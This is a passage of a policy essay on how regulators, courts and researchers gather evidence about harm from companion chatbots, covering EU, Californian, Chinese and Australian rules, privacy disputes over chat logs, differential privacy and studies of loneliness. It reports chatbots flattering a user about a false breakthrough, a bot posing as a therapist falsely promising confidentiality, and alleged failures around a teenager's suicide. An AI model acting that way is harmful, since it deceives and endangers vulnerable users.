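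Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act have little effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026 to amend the Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The chapter containing Articles 72 and 73 was not postponed. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the first section of chapter III among the postponed parts, and that section contains the test for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the two duties will cover almost no systems until it applies.

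Even then, they will not cover many chatbots, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and access to credit, but not companionship. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty covers the models behind ChatGPT and its main rivals, but it too applies only after a serious incident.

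California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. As enacted, the law also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Each report must describe the operator's procedures and state how many referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, which it can count whether or not any user came to harm. The reports must not include personal information, and the office will publish the data on its website.

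A referral count is hard to interpret without the number of users, which the law doesn't require companies to report. The count also rises if a company makes its detector more sensitive, so a regulator that treated a high count as a bad result would give companies a reason to detect less. Researchers could learn more from one company's counts over several years if the company also disclosed when it changed its detector.

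### Duties to watch users directly

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the product, while protecting their privacy, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or another emergency contact. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to take a break.

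This is the only instrument described here that requires somebody to look for dependence itself. The two-hour reminder only requires measuring time, but judging dependence is much harder because the provider has to decide how much attachment is too much and infer it from messages and hours of use. The draft sets no threshold, so two companies could both comply while one flagged one user in a hundred and the other flagged one in a million.

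Most of the resulting data would stay with the provider, but the draft requires services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to carry out safety assessments for the provincial authorities. These would cover how long people use the service and how well it recognises users at high risk. Officials would therefore receive a company's account of its own monitoring, and would have the same problem eSafety had when it received unverified answers.

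A company could use a score for each user's emotional dependence to decide whom to protect, but its marketing department could use the same score to identify who is least likely to cancel. Whether companies should monitor users this closely at all is as much a question of privacy as of evidence.

### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets independent researchers obtain data that a company does not want to share. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and are studying a systemic risk, such as serious harm to people's mental well-being. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data. Detailed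 rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025.

This power could provide evidence that the studies of chat logs lacked. A team might ask for a year of usage data from a random sample of accounts, including those of people who came to no harm, and follow each account over time. The company wouldn't choose the research question or approve the paper.

The law was written with social networks and online shops in mind, so chatbots fit it awkwardly. The clearest case is xAI's chatbot Grok when it operates inside the social network X, which is a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's functions there. ChatGPT is certainly big enough to be designated. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, puts its European users at more than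 100 million. But the Act has no category for chatbots, and the part of ChatGPT that most resembles a regulated service is its web search. Even if the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, lawyers can still argue about whether researchers may request data on conversations that involve no search, which would include most conversations about loneliness.

Australia may go further. In September, the government published a draft of its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, which would give online services a duty of care to their users. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, it would also impose new reporting duties and set up data access for approved researchers. The lower house of parliament has since passed an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital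 safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment would require services to protect children from such chatbots without banning children from using them. If companies have to prevent dependence, researchers with access to the data could check whether they succeed.

### What a lawsuit brings out

Lawsuits have so far produced the most detailed public evidence about individual users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. That August his parents brought the first wrongful death case against OpenAI. Their complaint is an allegation, but much of it consists of counts from his chat records. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

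The complaint also draws on the scores that OpenAI's moderation system assigns to messages. According to the family's lawyers, the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages per week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The complaint alleges that despite these flags, OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. If that is right, the company had a behavioural signal that grew steadily for four months and failed to act on it, just as it failed to act in the case of Allan Brooks.

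OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that the complaint quoted his chats without their context. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't compare them with the excerpts. The counts, if correct, show what Adam and ChatGPT wrote and what the system flagged, but a court still has to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. The ratio of 1,275 to 213 is also ambiguous by itself, because a chatbot that mentioned a suicide hotline in every reply would also have a high ratio.

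A court can order a company to hand over internal emails, test results and records of decisions, which no outside researcher can do. Courts can even order access to the chats of millions of people unconnected to a case. But the public may never see this material. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, and a settlement usually ends the search for evidence. Goutbeek counts at least seven further suicide-related cases against OpenAI. Such cases reach court only if someone dies or suffers badly and the family finds the logs, suspects the chatbot and hires a lawyer.

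### Surveys and experiments by authorities

An authority can also collect its own evidence from the public. For its work on chatbots, eSafety surveyed a representative sample of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, though only 8% had used a companion. The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children* reports that about one in five users described a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, such as harmful advice or controlling behaviour. Because eSafety chose the sample, it could calculate these proportions, which can't be done from complaints alone.

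In the survey, nearly half of the children who had used these products said that one had made them feel something negative, such as worried, angry or hopeless. Only 10% of those children told the chatbot so every time or most times. Researchers who rely on chat logs can therefore miss this distress, because a classifier can only detect what users type.

Unlike surveys, experiments can show which feature of a product produced a feeling. An authority could adapt the default-setting experiments of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to chatbots. It could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of the same app, one that remembers earlier conversations by default and one that asks first, and compare how long each group uses it. Because the assignment is random, a large difference must come from the setting.

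An experiment on a mock-up lasts an hour, and its participants know that they are in a study. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 now lets the CMA go further by requiring a very large technology company to vary its service for some users and report what happens. Companies constantly run such experiments, known as A/B tests, for their own purposes, but public bodies can rarely order them. The power exists to promote competition, so the CMA couldn't use it just to find out whether an app makes people lonely. It also covers only companies and activities that the CMA has designated, and the designation of Google's search business in October 2025 left out the Gemini assistant.

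Goutbeek proposes another model based on Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. Independent assessors would examine companion chatbots for features that encourage dependence, and the results would inform both buyers and regulators. Engineers know from decades of car accidents which crash measurements predict injury, but the equivalent knowledge about chatbots has to come from real users first.

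### A slow change with no incident

Leah, a hypothetical 17-year-old, talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes a day in January. By December she talks to it for four hours a day, has given up football, sees her friends less and sleeps badly. She likes the chatbot and rates it highly. She never mentions suicide or complains, and nothing happens on any single day that her parents would report.

| Instrument | Who sees the data | What it would show about Leah |
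|---|---|---|
| The FTC's questions | FTC staff; the public, in aggregate | Her hours, merged with those of other teenagers |
| eSafety's notices | eSafety; the public, in summary | Nothing about her, but whether the company looks for cases like hers |
| Incident reports under the AI Act | A national authority | Nothing, because there was no serious incident |
| Reports under California's SB 243 | The Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | Nothing, because she received no crisis referral |
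| China's draft measures | Mainly the company | Her long sessions, and her dependence if the company recognises it |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Her whole year, if the service is covered and her account is in the sample |
| A lawsuit | The parties and the court | Her full log, but only if her family sues |
| An experiment | The authority, then the public | Nothing about her, but whether a feature keeps people like her talking |

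The duties that depend on an incident don't cover Leah, and the count of crisis referrals doesn't include her. This gap is serious because these laws also fail to cover the slow harms that pre-release tests are worst at catching. Only the company could notice the change in Leah while it was happening, and it earns money from her four hours. Researchers with access to the data could establish how many users change in the same way, but their findings would probably come too late to help her.

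Regulators could narrow the gap by asking how many accounts had tripled their daily minutes over six months and stayed at the new level, instead of asking for monthly percentiles as the FTC did. This count would include Leah and exclude heavy users who had merely replaced lighter ones. It would also include a student who had begun to write a novel with the chatbot, so the regulator would need to survey a sample of these users about their sleep, work and friendships. Neither the count nor the survey would require anyone to read users' conversations.

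### Panic, vague definitions and medical device law

Some critics think legislators are demanding too much too soon. Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" about chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Ambrose argues that every new technology sets off a rush to protect children, and that legislators are now copying measures from social media that don't work there either, such as age checks for all users and outright bans. Ambrose also objects to "nebulous" definitions of harm and to the idea of online addiction, and opposes legal limits on time spent with a chatbot.

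The complaint about definitions is reasonable. The FTC's "any actual or potential adverse effect" suits a study meant to discover what companies know, but it would be unworkable as the basis for a fine, because almost any conversation has a potential adverse effect. The Chinese draft is open to the same objection, since it would require companies to intervene against addiction without defining it. Leah's case is disputable too. Her four hours a day might be a symptom of loneliness that had another cause, or they might be what she enjoyed most in a bad year.

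Ambrose's warning about a patchwork of state laws also applies to evidence. If one state counts crisis referrals, another counts users at risk, and they define companion chatbots differently, nobody can combine or compare the figures. A single federal format would be better for researchers as well as companies.

The objection is weaker against the demand for information, and Ambrose doesn't press it much there. Ambrose accepts that suicides and violence have established "a clear need" for effective rules, and recommends transparency and more money for research. Ambrose disagrees with JCOTS mainly about what to do before the evidence arrives. JCOTS would legislate now and review each law's effects afterwards, while Ambrose would give parents more of the responsibility, through controls over time limits and privacy settings. In Leah's case that might work better than anything in the table,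 since a parent who saw a chart of her hours could ask her about them. Parental controls would do nothing for an adult who lives alone, and they would leave regulators no better informed about everyone else.

Existing law can also obstruct the studies regulators need, according to Goutbeek. In the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as a treatment, so millions of people can use it for their mental health without any medical regulator having approved it. But Goutbeek argues that if psychiatrists studied its harms in a clinical setting, the chatbot would count as a medical device. The researchers would then be subject to rules meant for manufacturers, even though they can't inspect the product's inner workings.

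Some kinds of research are still possible. The Danish psychiatrists who searched ten million clinical notes did not give anyone a chatbot, and the British trial of medical advice used volunteers who imagined being ill. The obstacle is greatest for a trial that would follow psychiatric patients, some with a chatbot and some without, for long enough to see who gets worse. Legislators could remove it by exempting studies of products already on sale to the public, provided an ethics committee supervises the studies. Goutbeek also doubts that regulators can enforce the EU's existing rules without such evidence, since the harms occur in private conversations, often outside the product's intended use, and affect some users far more than others.

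## The privacy case against watching users

Every method described so far requires a record of what users do, and most require a person or a program to read private messages. Some privacy advocates regard this as a harm in itself, even when the aim is to find people who need help. The legal scholar Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares companion apps to consumer DNA tests, another business that collects and reuses intimate data, and calls the apps non-consensual experimentation. The campaign group Privacy International, in *From chatbots to adbots*, points out that chat logs can include questions about a user's health, which companies could reuse for advertising or for training their models.

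### When people stop confiding

An airline pilot who has suicidal thoughts might tell only a chatbot, because a diagnosis could cost him his licence. If he then learns that the company scores his messages for suicide risk and might alert its staff or his family, he may never mention the subject again. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up something lawful, and perhaps good for them, because they expect someone to be watching. The pilot loses the only place where he talked about his illness. The company's count of suicidal messages also falls, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that users had become safer.

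China's draft measures would be especially likely to keep a suicidal user from speaking openly, since mentioning suicide would bring in an employee and an emergency contact. Less visible monitoring can have the same effect once users hear about it. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

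The size of the chilling effect is hard to measure because there is no record of what people decided not to type. ChatGPT kept gaining users in 2026, after a year of publicity about lawyers demanding its chats, so fear of exposure has not driven people away in large numbers. Some users would also welcome more attention to their chats. Allan Brooks, for one, sent OpenAI excerpts from his own conversation. If the Raine family's complaint is accurate, OpenAI's system flagged Adam's messages and nobody acted, so the monitoring reduced his privacy without protecting him.

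### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and ChatGPT's answers may contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", even if users had chosen to delete their chats. OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats indefinitely after 26 September, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), though the Times still wanted it to keep some of the data from April to September.

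The news organisations also wanted to read the chats. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 they asked for 120 million of the tens of billions OpenAI had. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the news organisations accepted. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He considered users' privacy adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifiers and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the chats. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein found that case different, partly because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

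Privacy advocates would say that the pilot chose to send his message to a chatbot but never agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read it in a copyright dispute. OpenAI made a similar argument on its users' behalf, but it had chosen to keep the chats. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", the lecturer Ryan Kriger says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

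Deleting chats sooner would protect users from such orders, but it would also destroy evidence. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Deletion could also keep a family from finding out what a chatbot had told their son.

### Character.AI's chats in a bankruptcy sale

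The maker of the companion app Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. The assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, as Newsweek's Lauren Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

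Character.AI users had reason to expect their chats to stay private. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that, during tests by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already permitted the transfer of user data in the sale.

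The first offer in Character.ai's sale was $10 million from a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Rijo (2026) writes in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the offer depended on a court order transferring the chats without users' further consent. Oregon's attorney general warned that the buyer could resell the chats and wouldn't have to honour deletion requests, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

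On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will run the platform and users will keep their accounts and chats. The sale also excludes the accounts of under-18s, which will help children only if the company knows their real age. North Carolina's attorney general says the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, in a statement that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge still has to approve the deal, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

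According to the attorneys general, the data also include risk scores that Character.AI gave to flagged users, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Even if the company calculated the scores to protect people, a new owner could use them to find users who are easy to exploit. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) describes bankruptcy in EPIC's *AI Weekly* as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". The sale is a strong argument for deleting risk scores soon after staff have acted on them, but a weaker one against calculating them at all. Some of the objecting states also want more protection from chatbots. Phillips notes, for example, that Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, accusing it of subjecting residents to an "uncontrolled experiment" without adequate safety measures.

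### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

Companies also create new records about their users. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a person for use in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study accepted at the ACM Web Conference, examined these notes in data donated by 80 regular users, 50 of them in Europe and 27 in the United States. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Their files contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80.

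ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without any request that the researchers could detect. However, they looked for requests by searching the users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "save". The terms they list are all English, so they may have missed requests in German, Italian, French or Spanish.

About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a note that someone feared failure. The category is broad, and nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal. About 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often about health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. A language model labelled the entries, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human readers 74% of the time about the legal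 categories and 93% of the time about the psychological ones.

Most of the notes accurately reflected what users had written, and users can read and delete them. But a memory makes a person much easier to profile. Someone looking for a user's fear of failure might have to read thousands of messages in a chat log, but could find it in one sentence of the memory.

### Removing names and hiding small groups

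The simplest technical safeguard is for companies to remove names, addresses and other identifiers before anyone reads the chats, as OpenAI did with the 20 million ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Judge Wang saw no demonstrated risk to users with both this safeguard and the protective order in place. The National Law Review is more cautious and advises organisations to treat removing identifiers as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee. The remaining story can still identify someone. Even if every name were removed from Nadia's conversation about her sister, Marta would recognise the message that ended their relationship.

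The minimum cluster size in Anthropic's Clio makes it harder to single anyone out, but the description of a large cluster can still include one person's secret. Clio instructs language models to leave such details out. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *Urania* that these instructions may not work as well with future models, so nobody can state exactly how much privacy Clio guarantees. An attacker might also open many accounts and fill a cluster with invented conversations resembling the target's. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can be extracted from such cluster summaries.

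### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a published result. It works by adding random noise to calculations, so that an outsider can't tell with confidence whether a particular conversation was in the data. Formally, a randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results:

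Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much difference one record can make, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and a summary about cutting off relatives would appear 10% of the time without Nadia's conversation. With her conversation, it could appear at most 27% of the time, because when ε is 1, one record can multiply the probability by at most e, or about 2.7. Anyone who saw the summary would learn little about whether she had used the chatbot.

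Urania, a system from Google, applies this to chat logs. Like Clio, it turns each conversation into an embedding and groups similar ones, but it adds noise when calculating the centres of the clusters. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster that appears too small. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from the most common keywords. This second model never sees the conversations, so the summary can't name Nadia's sister, Marta, unless her name is on the keyword list.

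Liu and colleagues tested Urania on the public LMSYS collection. They compared it with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. In this table, total ε is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found | How often a model preferred Urania's summary |
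|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% | Not compared |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

At the strictest setting, Urania lost more than nine-tenths of the topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The language model that compared the summaries still preferred Urania's, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused. That doesn't help someone looking for harm much, since a good summary of a common topic doesn't make up for a missing one. When the model rated the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

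The "high" setting is not very strict either. With an ε of 5, including one conversation could in theory make a result 148 times as likely, enough to raise a 0.5% chance to 74%. That is the worst case, and in a simulated attack Urania leaked less than the copy of Clio. But the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so someone who has had hundreds has much weaker protection. It also applies only to what the company publishes. If the company has kept the original chats, a court or a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can still obtain them.

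Google has since used Urania on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. The results appear in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Viral trends suit the method because thousands of people ask for much the same thing.

### Three transplant patients

Suppose that after an update, a chatbot tells three kidney-transplant patients to stop taking their anti-rejection tablets. The company would want to know within hours. But very few people have a transplant at a given hospital in a given month, so a nurse or relative could recognise the patients from a short description, even without names.

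A rule that hides groups of fewer than 20 would hide these three. Urania's method probably wouldn't give them a cluster of their own. If it did, the noise would have to raise the cluster's count from three to at least 20 for it to appear. With an ε of 1 for cluster sizes, the chance of that much noise is about one in 33 million.

Lowering the minimum size wouldn't solve the problem. If an alarm for this kind of advice were differentially private, again with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, removing one patient's conversation could reduce the probability of an alarm by a factor of at most e. Removing all three could reduce it by a factor of at most e³, or about 20. So if the company allows at most a 1% chance of an alarm when there are no such patients, the alarm can detect the three at most about 20% of the time. For ten patients the factor is about 22,000, so the limit no longer matters in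 practice. *SHIP* (2026) compares several differentially private methods, and engineers may find ways to lose fewer of the common topics, but the limit applies to every such method because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

The company could wait until more patients had received the same advice, but some of them might lose their kidneys in the meantime. If it doesn't wait, somebody has to see results without the usual privacy protection, as Anthropic's staff do in safety investigations. Searching only the chatbot's replies, as Microsoft's detector does, would reduce the intrusion, but a reply about anti-rejection tablets still reveals that the user has had a transplant.

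### Donors and trusted intermediaries

Data donation produced the memory study and the chat-log study of 19 people who reported harm, both of which contain details that no company had published. It seems to avoid only part of the privacy conflict, because users choose to hand over their logs but the other people in a conversation haven't agreed to anything. If Nadia donated her log, researchers would read about Marta's supposed narcissism without Marta's knowledge. Researchers may also pass the data on. Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the memory entries, and the chat-log team used a Google model.

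Donors can share only the data the company gives them, and *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found that the amount varies greatly between services. Donation is also slow. The three transplant patients would have to realise that the chatbot was at fault, request their logs and find a researcher who wanted them, and by then more people might have followed the same advice.

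A trusted intermediary, such as a university or public health agency, could study everyone's logs and publish only the results. It would have no product to sell and less temptation to use a risk score for marketing. The EU's rules for vetted researchers already work somewhat like this. But users wouldn't have consented to the intermediary either, and it could be hacked or receive a court order like the one OpenAI received. Legislators could reduce these dangers by requiring the intermediary to delete the data after each study and by banning anyone from using the data again in lawsuits or for sales. That ban, however, could also stop an injured user from obtaining the evidence.

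The intermediary would still have to decide what to do about the three patients. It could publish nothing about them and ask the company to correct the model, which would protect other users without exposing anyone. But to find out whether the patients had stopped taking their tablets, it would have to contact them, and they would learn that someone had been reading their messages.

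## Did the chatbot cause the harm, or did troubled people use it more?

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 200 of them are lonely, and talking to it doesn't affect anyone's loneliness. Lonely people spend more evenings alone, so half of them become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the others. Combining the company's logs with a survey would give this table.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
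|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Light users | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

Heavy users are four times as likely to be lonely as light users, although the chatbot did not make them lonely. If the company shut it down, 200 people would still be lonely. The table could be identical if the chatbot had made people lonely.

Such figures have three possible explanations. Heavy use may make people lonely. Lonely people may turn to the chatbot, which researchers call reverse causation. Or a third factor, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may both make people lonely and leave them more free evenings to use the chatbot, which is called confounding. All three can operate in one person. A man might start talking to a chatbot because his marriage has ended, and then see less of his friends because he is always talking to it. Limiting his use would help only as far as the use itself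 harms him, and otherwise it might take away a comfort.

### Logs matched with surveys

Unlike most studies of chat logs, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also asked users about themselves. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. They focused on people who had been among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. A pop-up survey drew 4,076 replies.

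The heavy users' conversations contained more emotional cues of every kind. Even among heavy users, most people rarely showed any given cue, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Survey respondents who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more of the cues, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real. But only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English for this comparison.

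Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 of the heavy users over three months. Most showed little change or fewer cues, and a few showed more. The team couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in these few people's lives had caused the increase, because OpenAI didn't know enough about them. For example, a woman's messages might grow more affectionate every week after her sister's death, even if she never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

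Repeated surveys can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Knowing the order of events also doesn't rule out confounding, because a failing marriage might lead someone to turn to a chatbot in March and to feel isolated by June.

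Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 answered the second survey about a year later. The paper reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. It applies a statistical correction for the 743 who dropped out, but any such correction depends on assumptions about them. Some may have recovered and lost interest, and others may have been too unwell to answer.

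Reports can easily present correlations like these as cause and effect. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts* (2025), a policy commentary from Cambridge, says there is "growing evidence" that emotional conversations with chatbots can increase loneliness, then cites the OpenAI and MIT finding that heavier daily users were lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes research in which people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. These people may have sought support because their well-being was already low.

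### A better mood by the end of the chat

Anthropic tried to measure change within a single conversation. Its researchers took about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 and selected those in which people wanted coaching, counselling, company or relationship advice. A language model then rated the emotional tone of the user's first three and last three messages, from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), conversations with at least six user messages typically ended slightly more positively than they began, though the most common result was no change.

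A conversation that ends more cheerfully than it began is poor evidence of lasting benefit. People tend to start these conversations at a bad moment, and many would have felt a little better half an hour later anyway. They also thank the chatbot before they leave, which can make the ending look more positive. Someone who finds the replies useless may give up before the sixth message and so be left out of the results.

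The rating can also mislead. Anthropic told the model to ignore the subject and judge only the feeling expressed, so "I feel such peace thinking about death", Anthropic's own example, counts as positive. Allan Brooks's messages might have been rated positive on the day ChatGPT told him his formula was a breakthrough. The model also classified only 67.6% of a standard set of tweets correctly as positive, negative or neutral.

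Relief straight after a chat can still be real. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. Over a week, people were less lonely after each use, but they could feel this relief each time whether or not their underlying loneliness was improving.

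### What chance decided in the trials

Random assignment stops lonely people from sorting themselves into one group, but it protects only the comparisons that the researchers actually randomised.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that the OpenAI and MIT team also ran. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

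None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who spent longer with the chatbot had worse outcomes, but they chose how long to spend. This much-quoted result is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, and reverse causation could explain it as it explains the invented table.

An earlier analysis of the trial, which Phang and colleagues summarised in April 2025, was more favourable to voice. After adjusting for time spent, it reported less loneliness and dependence among voice users than among text users. That adjustment can undo the benefit of randomisation. If an engaging voice keeps almost everyone talking for an hour and a dull one keeps only the loneliest, comparing the people who stayed for an hour means comparing ordinary users with lonely ones.

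On average, participants became less lonely over the four weeks and socialised less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether either change would have happened without it. More than six in ten of the 2,539 people recruited didn't complete the study.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford instead randomised how friendly the chatbot was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. They did this by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and to discuss either their feelings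 or government policy. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warm versions produced more attachment. On 100-point scales, people assigned to them scored about 6 points higher than users of the cold versions on sadness when the week's conversations ended, 3 points higher on reliance, and 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. As the novelty wore off, the warm versions' lead in how engaging participants found them fell from 11 points at first to 4 by the twentieth session.

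Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants, but a quarter of people would show it if wanting and liking each independently had an even chance of rising or falling. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern.

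The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The team combined questionnaires about depression, anxiety and well-being into an emotional health score, and measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's scores vary. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD.

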